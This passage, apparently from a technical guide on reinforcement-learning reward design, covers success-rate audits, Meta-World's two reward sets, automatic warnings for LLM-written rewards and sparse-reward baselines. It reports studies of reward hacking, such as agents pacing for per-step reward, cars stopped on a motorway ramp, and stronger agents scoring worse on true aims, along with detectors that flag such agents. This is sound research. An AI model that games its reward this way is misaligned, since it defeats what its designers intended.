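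CARD's rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on ten of 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, and clearly better on three of those ten. On a door-unlocking task, the first revision of the reward made no difference. After the screening feedback, the model added a large reward for completing the task, and the success rate rose sharply. Removing this feedback made results worse on all three tasks where Sun and colleagues tried it.

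*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that CARD used about a tenth as many training steps as competing systems and performed worse, though by less than the difference in training would suggest. Screening explains only part of the reduction in training steps, since CARD also writes one reward per round while the others write eight.

CARD compares the average reward per step in successful and failed episodes. It doesn't compare totals because a successful episode usually ends as soon as the task is done, while a long failure can collect more reward by lasting longer. But the agent maximises the total, so CARD's test can miss the kind of flaw discussed earlier. In the DoorKey example that gives 0.02 for each forward step, solving the task returns 1.4 in 30 steps (0.047 per step), while pacing returns 7.5 in 500 steps (0.015 per step). This reward would pass CARD's test even though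 an agent trained on it would do best by pacing, a flaw that comparing total returns would have revealed.

### Comparisons that nobody makes

Each of these checks covers only the episodes or steps that somebody supplies, whereas training searches through all the behaviour the agent can produce. A designer checking the Lego-stacking reward might have compared a red block on top of the blue one with a red block lying on the table, and found that the reward ranked them correctly. The designer would have had to think of an upside-down block to discover the flaw.

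The choice of configuration matters as much as the choice of behaviours to compare. P23 could have found the flaw in the food-and-water reward without training any agents, by comparing the total reward for fetching food with the total for standing at the water, but only if it used the nine-step layout.

Muslimani and colleagues warn that episodes from one part of a task won't reveal errors elsewhere. They suggest collecting visibly different episodes, for example by partly training agents on several different rewards. This produces behaviour that the designer might not have imagined, but it uses some of the compute saved by not training. Stored episodes, like CARD's, have a similar limit. They show what agents did under earlier rewards, and a revised reward may create a loophole that none of those agents had reason to use.

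These checks also don't test whether an agent can learn from the reward. The bit-flipping reward, for example, ranks episodes correctly, but an ordinary learner makes no progress on long strings.

A single wrong comparison is therefore much stronger evidence than a long list of right ones. Knox and colleagues suggest a way to find more comparisons after training an agent. When the agent does something odd, the designer copies the episode, changes as little as possible to remove the odd behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original episode has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

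## Measuring success separately from reward

Checks made before training can miss behaviour that nobody imagined, so the designer also has to measure whether the trained agent does the task. In a *success-rate audit*, the designer writes a test of task completion that doesn't depend on the reward, records its result alongside each episode's return, and looks for agents that get high returns but seldom succeed.

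### How an audit works

In DoorKey, the agent succeeds if it reaches the goal square. In Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, an attempt succeeds if the object is within a set distance of its goal position (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues, 2021, *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*). Meta-World's software reports this result separately from the reward. ObjectRL, a software library, includes a few lines of code that replace the reward with the success signal, for training an agent on completion alone.

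The return is a poor substitute for this signal. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps, and the reward rises from 0 to 10 as the arm gets closer to finishing, then stays at 10 while the task is done. One agent holds the object just short of the goal and gets 9.5 at every step, for a return of 4,750. Another fumbles for 300 steps at 2 per step, then finishes and gets 10 at each of the last 200 steps, for a return of 2,600. Only the second agent did the task, but its return is much lower. Wang, Bing and colleagues (2023) note in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* that Meta-World uses success rates because reward values do not directly show how successful a policy is.

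The designer can judge whether a return is suspiciously high by comparing it with the return from a successful episode. In the DoorKey example where each forward step earned 0.02, solving the task returned 1.4, so an agent that averages far more than that while failing has found a loophole.

A single average can hide the pattern of failures. An agent that always succeeds on 45 tasks and never on the other five averages 90%, the same as an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on all 50. The first result points to five bad rewards, while the second looks more like unfinished training. Likewise, an average over all 12 layouts of the food-and-water grid would hide that P23's reward fails only when food and water are on opposite corners.

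The third breakdown is by *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Retraining with new seeds shows whether a failure comes from the reward or from bad luck. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes an experiment that trained an agent on each of the 25 pairings of five reward functions with five seeds. On the 8-by-8 DoorKey grid, the choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variance in success and the seed for almost none. On KeyCorridor, a harder task in which the agent searches rooms off a corridor, the reward accounted for about half. The other half came from particular combinations of reward and seed or from other chance effects. These estimates are rough because each task had only 25 agents, and the 95% interval for KeyCorridor runs from 0 to 90%. Still, they suggest that one failed run is much stronger evidence about the reward on DoorKey than on KeyCorridor.

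### Fifty robot tasks and two sets of rewards

Meta-World is unusually informative about hand-written rewards because its developers wrote two sets of them, each covering all 50 tasks. The tasks include closing a door, opening a drawer, pushing a coffee mug, and picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. In *Meta-World+* (2025), McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original benchmark, describe how both sets came about.

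The first set, called V1, began as a single reward for picking up an object and placing it beyond a wall. It led the arm through a fixed sequence:

1. Move the gripper above the object and open it.
2. Lower the gripper.
3. Close the gripper near the object, and remember that this has happened.
4. Rise high enough to clear any wall.
5. Move above the goal.
6. Lower the gripper to the goal.

For other tasks, the developers removed the steps they didn't need. For example, the reward for reaching a point kept only the part about moving towards the goal. The benchmark's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions*, still describes V1 as a modified version of this one task.

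This approach worked reasonably well on some tasks. McLean and colleagues report that on others, optimizing the reward would never lead to a high success rate. This suggests misspecified rewards more than slow learning, although McLean and colleagues do not publish the returns that would settle the question. According to Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, the developers rewrote many of the rewards because users of the benchmark complained on the project's website.

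Wang and colleagues trained separate agents on three tasks. With the V1 rewards, the agents pushed an object to a goal 100% of the time but reached a point only 52% of the time, even though reaching is the first part of pushing. With the new rewards, success at reaching rose to 86%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the V1 reward caused the low success rate, but say that unsuitable training settings could also explain it.

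For the second set, V2, the developers wrote a mostly separate reward for each task, with four aims:

- The PPO algorithm should reach a high success rate within 20 million steps.
- The reward should not dictate movements that the task itself doesn't require, such as lifting the arm to avoid obstacles.
- All 50 rewards should have a similar scale.
- The reward should depend only on the current situation, with no memory of earlier steps.

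Each V2 reward is built from conditions such as "the gripper is near the object". A condition has a value between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 when the situation satisfies it. To combine two conditions with values $a$ and $b$ that must both hold, the developers used a formula called the Hamacher product:

$$H(a,b) = \frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

If $b$ is 1, the result is $a$, so a condition that already holds has no further influence. If both values are 0.9, the result is about 0.82. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is about 0.10, so doing well on one condition doesn't make up for neglecting the other. The developers then multiplied the result by 10, which seemed to help PPO learn.

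When PPO did badly on a task, the designers added conditions to that task's reward until the agent performed well enough. They therefore used the success rate to decide whether to accept or reject a reward. They had difficulty fully meeting the first three aims at once, but PPO eventually reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

This is substantial evidence that people can write usable rewards for many different tasks if they check success and keep revising. But the revised reward fell short of 90% success on up to five tasks, and even 90% is well below success every time. McLean and colleagues give no figures for individual tasks here, so the remaining failures might be spread evenly or concentrated in a few positions of the object and goal.

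### Ten tasks under the old and new rewards

The developers revised the V2 rewards until PPO succeeded, so they might have overfitted the rewards to PPO, as Booth and colleagues' experts did with theirs. Later experiments by McLean and colleagues provide some evidence against this. The researchers trained single agents to do 10 or 50 tasks at once, using methods built on a different algorithm, and every method did better with V2.

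The table gives success rates for three of these methods, which differ mainly in how the tasks share parts of the agent's neural network. For each method, McLean and colleagues trained agents with ten seeds and tested each agent in 50 episodes per task, one for each goal position. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of extreme runs.

| Method | Ten tasks, V1 | Ten tasks, V2 | Fifty tasks, V1 | Fifty tasks, V2 |
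|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% | 18.6% | 58.4% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

(A second table in the same paper gives 72.0% for MOORE on 50 tasks with V2.)

The tasks and the success test stayed the same, so the differences come from the rewards and how well each method learns from them. The developers had earlier replaced the V1 rewards with V2 without clearly documenting the change, and later papers misleadingly compared results across the two sets. A 2024 paper listed Soft Modularization at 71.8% on ten tasks and MOORE at 88.7%, but the first figure came from V1 and the second from V2. When McLean and colleagues trained both methods on the same rewards, Soft Modularization scored higher on ten tasks with either set.

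McLean and colleagues think the main advantage of V2 is the scale of its rewards. The V1 reward for picking and placing gives the agent slightly less than 0 per step at first and about 1,200 when it succeeds, while the V2 reward for the same task runs from 0 to 10.

The scale of rewards matters when one network estimates Q-values for several tasks. Training typically reduces the squared error of these estimates. If one task gives a reward of 1,200 per step and another gives 10, a 1% error in the first task's Q-values is 120 times as large as a 1% error in the second's. Squaring makes it 14,400 times as large, so training mostly improves the estimates for the first task. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy for that task, but it can stop the agent from learning the others.

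In the experiments, the error in the Q-values was much lower with V2, as this explanation predicts. But McLean and colleagues did not test scale by itself, which they could have done by dividing each V1 reward by its maximum. V1 and V2 also reward different things, and the V1 rewards had problems even when agents were trained on one task.

Two algorithms that learn how to adapt to unfamiliar tasks provide some further support for the scale explanation. MAML did about equally well with both sets of rewards, while RL² did much worse with V1. McLean and colleagues' version of MAML estimated returns in a way that is less sensitive to large rewards. RL² used a similar estimate but also fed the raw rewards into the agent's network. However, MAML's success rates were low enough with both sets that there was little room for a difference to appear.

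### Automatic warnings after a short training run

A program can run a simple version of the audit while somebody is still revising a reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests this with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which writes a reward. PPO trains an agent on that reward for 500 episodes. The program checks the results and sends the model the code, the mean return, the success rate and any warnings. The model can revise the reward up to three times, and the process stops early if the success rate reaches 95%. PPO then trains a new agent on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

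The warnings follow fixed rules:

| Warning | Condition | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| High return, low success | Mean shaped reward above 0.5 and success below 0.2 | Grid and reaching tasks |
| Shaping may be too weak | Mean shaped reward below 0.1 and success below 0.1 | Grid and reaching tasks |
| Learning has stalled | Success between 0.1 and 0.7, improvement below 0.05, more than 1,000 episodes | Longer trial runs only |
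| Return declining | Second half of the run averages less than 0.9 times the first half | Running and hopping |
| Return stagnant | The two halves differ by less than 5% of the first | Running and hopping |

The first rule targets *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing. The agent that walked in circles for 0.02 a step is an example. The thresholds make sense for these grid tasks because the task's own reward is at most 1 per episode. If fewer than 20% of episodes succeed, finishing contributes less than 0.2 to the average, so more than 0.3 must have come from shaping.

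However, that shaping reward isn't necessarily a flaw. Suppose a reward gives 0.5 once for picking up the key and 0.5 once for opening the door. An agent that has learned to do both but hasn't yet found the goal collects 1 and never succeeds. The rule would flag this agent even though it has learned most of the task.

The table shows success over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten seeds. The hand-crafted rewards are human-designed, with tuned bonuses.

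| Task | No shaping | Model's first draft | After revision | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5 by 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
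| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

On the larger DoorKey grid, agents almost never solved the task without shaping but solved it every time with the hand-crafted reward. The hand-crafted reward was the best of the four on that grid, but the revised model-written reward did far better than it on KeyCorridor. Hand-crafted shaping produced near-perfect agents on only two of the nine tasks, and on one of those the agent did just as well without it. On FourRooms, every shaped reward did worse than no shaping.

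These low figures could reflect either misspecified rewards or too little training. Some of the tasks require long sequences of actions, and 3,000 episodes may not be enough to learn them. Comparing the agents' returns with the return of a successful episode would help distinguish the two explanations, but the table includes only success.

### Whether the warnings caused the improvement

The extra training from the revisions does not alone explain the rise from 2.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey, since agents trained without shaping for the same total of 4,500 episodes reached only 4.7%. But several other comparisons in the study make it doubtful that the warnings caused most of the improvement.

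One version of the procedure sent the model the same figures and asked for a better reward, without any warnings or advice about common mistakes. Success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. In another version, the model received a fixed list of common mistakes, such as rewarding the agent at every step, but was not told which one it had made. Success was 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. The full procedure did better still, but with ten seeds the remaining gap could be due to chance. Most of the benefit on KeyCorridor seems to have come from the general advice.

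The study's worked example supports this. On one DoorKey run, the first draft of the reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and another 0.01 at every step for holding the key. The agent trained on it succeeded 29% of the time. The model removed the reward for holding the key and made other changes, and success rose to 67%, then 78%, and finally 99% after full training. By the published thresholds, this example should have triggered none of the warnings, because success was never below 20% and the trial runs were too short for the rule about stalled learning. The fixed list already included advice not to reward the agent at every step.

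A stricter test gave the model the same full task description and advice before its first draft. The researchers ran it with three language models on both tasks. Revision raised the average in five of the six cases, by 0.1 to 15.7 percentage points, and lowered it by 5.6 points in the sixth. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons.

An alternative procedure used the same number of model calls and training episodes. It had the model write two drafts, chose the better one using trial runs, revised it twice without warnings, and kept the best version. It averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the procedure with warnings, though neither difference was statistically significant.

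The warning about high return and low success may even have done harm. Without it, average success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor and from 93% to 95% on DoorKey. There were only three runs of each, and KeyCorridor results vary widely from run to run, but the change would make sense if the warning was flagging agents that were making progress. Longer trial runs also seemed to help on KeyCorridor, perhaps because they gave agents time to turn partial progress into success.

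These results do not count against measuring success, since the rival procedure also used success rates to choose between drafts. It remains uncertain whether applying a fixed rule can reveal *why* success is low.

### False alarms when a task has no finish

The same warning system failed clearly on two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Hopper (a one-legged hopper). The aim in both is to keep moving forward. Neither task has a point at which the agent succeeds, so the software recorded every episode as a failure. The high returns, around 2,000, combined with a success rate of zero to trigger the first warning in every round, however well the agent ran. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

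On Hopper, agents trained on the revised rewards averaged a return of 525. Agents trained on the environment's standard reward, with no revisions, averaged 882 for the same total number of episodes. On HalfCheetah, agents trained on the revised rewards averaged 2,040, and those trained on the first drafts averaged 2,190.

The researchers then switched off the success-based warnings for these tasks and used the two rules based on the return's trend. The false alarms stopped, but the results did not clearly improve. HalfCheetah agents averaged 2,215, too close to the first drafts' average to count as a gain, and Hopper agents averaged 472 with a shorter final training run. Longer training helped Hopper more than any change to the reward did.

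Designers should record a missing success signal as missing, not as failure. For a task without an end, they need another measure of what matters, such as distance covered before falling. The trend of the return can't replace this measure, because the return also rises steadily when an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function.

### What a perfect score proves

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. Suppose an agent fails in a proportion $p$ of all episodes, independently each time. The chance that it succeeds in $n$ test episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

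$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Episodes, all successful | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

McLean and colleagues used 50 episodes for each task. An agent that failed about one time in 17 would still have a 5% chance of completing all 50 without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a designer needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

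Running 3,000 test episodes is practical for one simulated agent. At 500 steps per episode, they take 1.5 million steps, compared with the 20 million allowed for training in Meta-World. But the calculation assumes that the test episodes are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet. Meta-World tests multi-task agents in the environments they trained in, so a perfect score there would be little evidence that an agent can succeed with new goal positions.

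The calculation also applies to a trained agent, whereas the reliability of a *reward* depends on how often training on it produces a good agent. The hand-crafted DoorKey reward led to 100% success over the last 100 episodes of each of ten training runs. That is 1,000 episodes but only ten runs, and ten good runs are compatible with a reward that fails in up to 26% of runs. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a bad one. McLean and colleagues needed about six hours to train one agent on ten tasks, so 300 runs would take about 75 days on the same machine.

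### Success that falls as agents get stronger

Running one learner many times doesn't show what a stronger learner will do with the same reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this problem by constructing nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They paired each flawed reward with a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. They trained agents on the flawed rewards, mostly varying the size of the agents' networks, and scored the agents by the true rewards.

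In five of the nine cases, the more capable agents scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden.

In one of the traffic problems, self-driving cars join a motorway full of human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, but the flawed reward is for a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged the self-driving cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Once the network was large enough, the agents stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the average journey took much longer because some cars never reached their destinations. A designer who had checked only the smaller agents would have found nothing wrong, and the rising return would have looked like further progress.

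Factors other than network size also lowered the true reward. In *Riverraid*, longer training on one flawed reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In a traffic problem, giving agents finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the flawed one stayed about the same.

Across 30 episodes, most of the flawed rewards were positively correlated with the true reward, including some that led to worse behaviour when agents optimized them. A reward can therefore match the designer's aims in ordinary episodes and still fail when a capable agent seeks out the episodes where the two differ.

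Pan and colleagues built the flaws into these rewards on purpose, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail this way. In the other four cases, greater capability did no clear harm.

They also looked for ways to detect the change when nobody can measure the true reward. Their detectors compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent and flagged large differences. A useful detector should usually give a bad agent a higher score than a good one. Each of the three detectors they reported did so less than 60% of the time on at least one of five tests, where guessing would give 50%.

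In the same year as this study, Skalse and colleagues published a formal definition of *reward hacking*, the usual name for collecting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this study's blocked motorway ramp to test their method for repairing rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng's method also compares an agent with a trusted one, but does so during training, as a penalty. Even with this work, the audit still needs to be repeated whenever the learner becomes more capable.

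### Who writes the success test

The success test is also written by hand, so it can be wrong too. In Meta-World, a person or team chose the distance threshold that decides how close counts as a success. Someone also has to decide whether an object that touches the goal and rolls away counts. In LavaGap, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into the lava, so a program that counted every early ending as a success would include agents that fell into the lava.

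A success test is usually easier to write than a reward, because the agent doesn't have to learn from it. The designer can ignore how the agent got there, examine the whole episode, and use information that the agent never sees. But the test can still have the same flaw as the reward if the designer bases both on the same idea. In the Lego experiment, a test that checked only the height of the red block's bottom face would have passed every upside-down block.

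People sometimes disagree about what success is. In Pan and colleagues' insulin problem, the flawed reward measured the risk to the patient's health, and the true reward measured the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger agents reduced the health risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient with little money, but a patient who could easily afford the insulin might call it a success.

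An agent trained on the reward has no direct incentive to exploit the success test. But a designer who keeps changing the reward until the success rate rises is selecting for whatever passes the test, which may include agents that reach the goal in an unnatural way. The test becomes less independent with each revision. Designers can guard against this by reserving some configurations, and if possible a second success test, for evaluating the final reward.

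## Comparing with an agent rewarded only for finishing

A success rate is hard to judge on its own. An agent that finishes 60% of the time may have a flawed reward, or it may be doing as well as its learning algorithm can on a hard task. Designers can compare it with a second agent rewarded only for completing the task. This *sparse-reward baseline* helps show how a dense reward improves or harms performance.

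### Two agents and two scores

The designer trains one agent on the dense reward and another on a sparse reward for completion, with the same learner, starting positions and number of training steps. *Support2Sim* (2026), a paper on robots trained in simulated copies of real scenes, describes such a set-up, in which each agent trains for 3,004,416 steps per task. The sparse reward is 1 if the task is complete at the final step and 0 otherwise.

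Both trained agents then run in the same test episodes, and a program records the dense return and the success rate of each. There are four possible results:

| Higher dense return | Higher success rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dense-trained agent | Sparse-trained agent | The dense reward is misspecified |
| Sparse-trained agent | Sparse-trained agent | The dense reward is at least hard to learn |
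| Dense-trained agent | Dense-trained agent | The dense reward helps, but may still have flaws |
| Sparse-trained agent | Dense-trained agent | The dense reward ranks these two agents wrongly, but training on it helps |

P23's reward for the food-and-water grid would give the first result when food and water are nine steps apart. An agent trained on it stays at the water and collects a dense return of 0.5 × 200 = 100, while an agent trained on the task metric fetches food and collects about 0.39 × 200 = 78. This result is strong evidence of misspecification but not proof, because a third behaviour might complete the task and earn more dense return than either agent. In that case, the reward's best policy would be right, but neither agent would have found it.

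In the second case, the agent trained on the dense reward has missed a behaviour that would earn it more of that reward, though the reward may also have a loophole that neither agent found.

The comparison is of little use if the sparse-trained agent learns nothing. The DoorKey agent that walked in circles solved its task about 5% of the time, while agents trained without shaping on a grid of that size succeeded about 2% of the time. The circling agent would score higher on both measures, even though its reward was badly misspecified.

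### Three versions of a reaching task

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, went further than most comparisons by scoring agents on each other's rewards. Their main task was Reacher, in which a simulated arm with two joints has to move its fingertip quickly to a randomly placed target and stay there. The target is larger in the easy version than in the hard one. They wrote the task in three ways:

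| Formulation | Reward at each step | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise $-\lVert x_{\text{goal}} - x_{\text{fingertip}}\rVert$ | Always 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | Always 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | Ends when the fingertip reaches the target almost at rest |

The guiding reward is dense and the other two are sparse. In the minimum-time formulation, the undiscounted return is minus the number of steps taken, so the best policy is the fastest one. If the agent runs out of time, the episode continues. The program moves the arm to a new starting position, leaves the target where it was, and can subtract a penalty for the time a reset would take on a real robot. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps gets a return of −(3 × 120 + 25) = −385.

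Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents on each formulation with SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard deep learning algorithm, using the same settings. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, somewhat more slowly with the contact reward, and slowest with the minimum-time reward. Learning also varied most between runs with the minimum-time reward.

The final agents ranked differently. In tests of 500 episodes, each 5,000 steps long, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside the target longer.

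The cross-scoring helps explain why. On the easy task, the minimum-time agents scored about as well on the guiding reward as the agents trained with it, and on the hard task they scored better. The hard task is therefore an example of the second result in the table of four, where the sparse-trained agent does better on both measures. The formula for the guiding reward also suggests that the reward is correct, since an agent maximises it by reaching the target quickly and staying there, which is what the designers wanted. The reward appears to be correct but hard to learn well, even though agents made quick early progress with it.

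Judged by the minimum-time reward, the guiding-trained and contact-trained agents did badly, mainly because they struggled to come almost to rest at the target.

These results don't isolate the effect of sparseness, because the minimum-time formulation also changes when episodes end. Suppose an arm needs 50 steps to reach the target. A fixed episode of 1,000 steps then contains one approach and 950 steps at the target, while the minimum-time formulation fits about 20 approaches into the same number of steps. Agents trained with the minimum-time formulation also have to stop at the target to finish, which may be why they stay there.

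The guiding and contact formulations differ only in the reward, so comparing them shows its effect more clearly. When scored by the contact reward, the contact-trained agents did as well as the guiding-trained ones or slightly better, so removing the distance term did no clear harm to the final result. Both did worse than the minimum-time agents, but much of that gap may have come from the different episode rules.

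### Whether an untrained agent ever reaches the goal

An agent rewarded only for finishing needs some chance successes to learn from, so Vasan and colleagues let an untrained agent act at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal.

The count depended heavily on the time limit. A longer limit gives each attempt more time, but the agent can waste that time stuck in an unhelpful position, and it gets fewer fresh starts. Agents learned better with the time limits that produced more hits, both on simulated reaching and on a task of swinging a ball into a cup. Vasan and colleagues therefore recommend treating the limit as a setting of the learner rather than part of the task.

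They decided that about 10 hits in 20,000 steps was enough. Their learner stores the last 100,000 steps and trains on random batches of 256. At that rate, a full store contains about 50 hits, or one in every 2,000 steps, so roughly one batch in eight includes a hit.

They then used this rule to choose time limits for four real robots that learned from camera images:

| Robot and goal | Time limit | Average hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps |
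|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: bring its camera close to a bean bag | 3 s | 12.6 | 60,000 |
| | 6 s | 13.0 | |
| | 30 s | 7.8 | |
| UR5 arm: approach a red spot on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create mobile robot: reach a green sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector mobile robot: approach and face its charger | 30 s | 11.0 | 160,000 |

All four robots learned their tasks from a reward of −1 per step, with five runs each. The UR5 arm needed about 1.1 hours of experience and the Vector robot about 4.4, not counting resets and charging. Vasan and colleagues also trained agents on the two arms with a guiding reward. The minimum-time agents were only marginally faster than these, a much smaller gap than in simulation. They stayed on the target longer in both settings.

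The robot experiments showed that tasks meeting the threshold were learnable, but they give little evidence about tasks below it. Counting how often an untrained agent reaches the goal is still a quick check to make before training a baseline. If the agent never reaches the goal in 20,000 steps, the baseline will probably fail too, and its failure won't be evidence about the dense reward.

### Tasks on which completion teaches too little

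The dependence on early success also appears in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, where a reward for completion alone improved a video model on mazes but not on FlowFree. The study also trained the model with dense rewards. The maze reward multiplied a score for connecting start to goal by a score for not crossing walls. The FlowFree reward was a weighted sum of four partial scores, including one for how much of the grid the valid paths covered.

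| Puzzle | Before | Completion reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

With 1,000 test puzzles of each kind, the difference on mazes could easily be due to chance, but the difference on FlowFree could not. The study reports that rewarding only completion also gave little useful signal on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The model started at 2.9% on Sokoban and reached 6.1% with a dense reward.

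The training method explains much of this. For each puzzle, the model generates 16 videos, and the algorithm favours those that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail, they all score 0 and the group provides no guidance. At a success rate of 2.4%, this would happen in about 68% of groups (0.976¹⁶) if all puzzles were equally hard. The true share is probably higher, because successes tend to cluster on the easier puzzles. At a success rate of 66.1%, almost every group contains both successes and failures.

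Robot manipulation is often more like FlowFree than mazes, in that agents rewarded only for finishing learn poorly. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), which introduced RDA, reports results on 12 simulated tabletop tasks, with 50 million training steps for each reward. Agents rewarded only for completion succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 74% for agents trained on the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards. For robot hands, *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) reports that two existing methods failed to learn from a sparse reward, so the researchers reran them with a hand-designed dense one. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) reports that agents on Meta-World struggled to learn stably from the success-only reward.

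Beating a baseline as weak as an agent rewarded only for finishing proves little about a dense reward's quality. On Lee and colleagues' tabletop tasks, hand-written dense rewards were far better than none, but agents trained with them succeeded only 74% of the time. With the same learner, rewards written and revised by language models raised success to between 87% and 90%, so the tasks themselves were not what limited the agents to 74%.

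A designer can sometimes strengthen the baseline without writing any shaping terms. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a program to tell successful episodes from unsuccessful ones, then rewards the agent for visiting the states and taking the actions typical of successes. The paper proves that this leaves the best policy unchanged, and its robots improved faster than when rewarded only for completion. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added a learned estimate of progress to a sparse reward on a real robot arm. With only ten trials per figure, successes rose from six to eight at stacking cups and from four to seven at putting a ball in a basket.

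### How long to train and what to measure

A sparse-trained agent may be worse only because it hasn't finished learning. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to align crystals for X-ray experiments. The agent sees a diffraction pattern, a picture of spots produced by X-rays scattering off the crystal, and chooses two angles by which to rotate it. It succeeds when the crystal is within five degrees of a symmetry direction. The dense reward at step $t$ is

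$$R_t = \frac{100\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)}{d_0\sqrt{t}}$$

where $d_t$ is the remaining angle to the nearest target. Reaching the target within 50 steps earns another 100. The sparse alternative gives −1 per step and the same 100 at the end.

Dividing by $\sqrt{t}$ makes the penalty for a retreat slightly smaller than the reward for the advance before it, which resembles the flaw in the bicycle reward. It is harmless here because each step of delay also reduces the reward for later progress. An agent that needs four equal advances collects 1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + 0.5 = 2.78 units by going straight. If it steps back once after the first advance, it needs six steps and collects about 2.23.

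Agents learned more slowly with the sparse reward than with the dense one, but ended up performing equally well. If Oppliger and colleagues had stopped training early, the dense reward would have looked better in every respect. They ran this comparison with five seeds on cubic crystals, the easiest of their three types because several directions count as targets. The result may not hold for crystals with fewer target directions.

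The choice of measure can also change how large the gap appears. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to touch a block. The sparse-trained agents were far behind on dense return, at about 120 out of a possible 200, but their success rate reached 95%, compared with 100% for the dense-trained agents. Slow but successful attempts earn a lower dense return because it depends on how soon the arm arrives and how close it stays.

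In that experiment, a program estimated the block's position from a single camera with an error of about 1.4 cm, which affected the dense reward at every step. Agents that started with the dense reward and later switched to the sparse one learned about as fast as those trained on the dense reward throughout, and ended with a return about 10 higher. This result comes from three seeds, but it suggests using completion as the reward late in training, as well as to judge the result.

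### Drones that won't turn away from a gate

The clearest recent case of a dense reward doing harm comes from drone racing. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) compared a sparser reward with the usual dense one, which rewards the drone each time it gets closer to the next gate. They tested each agent in 50 simulated runs of three laps.

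| Track | Dense: success | Dense: lap time | Sparse: success | Sparse: lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | – | 98% | 5.72 s |
| Complex | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | – | 0% | 10.08 s |

(On the last track, the sparse-trained drone completed a few single laps but never three in a row.)

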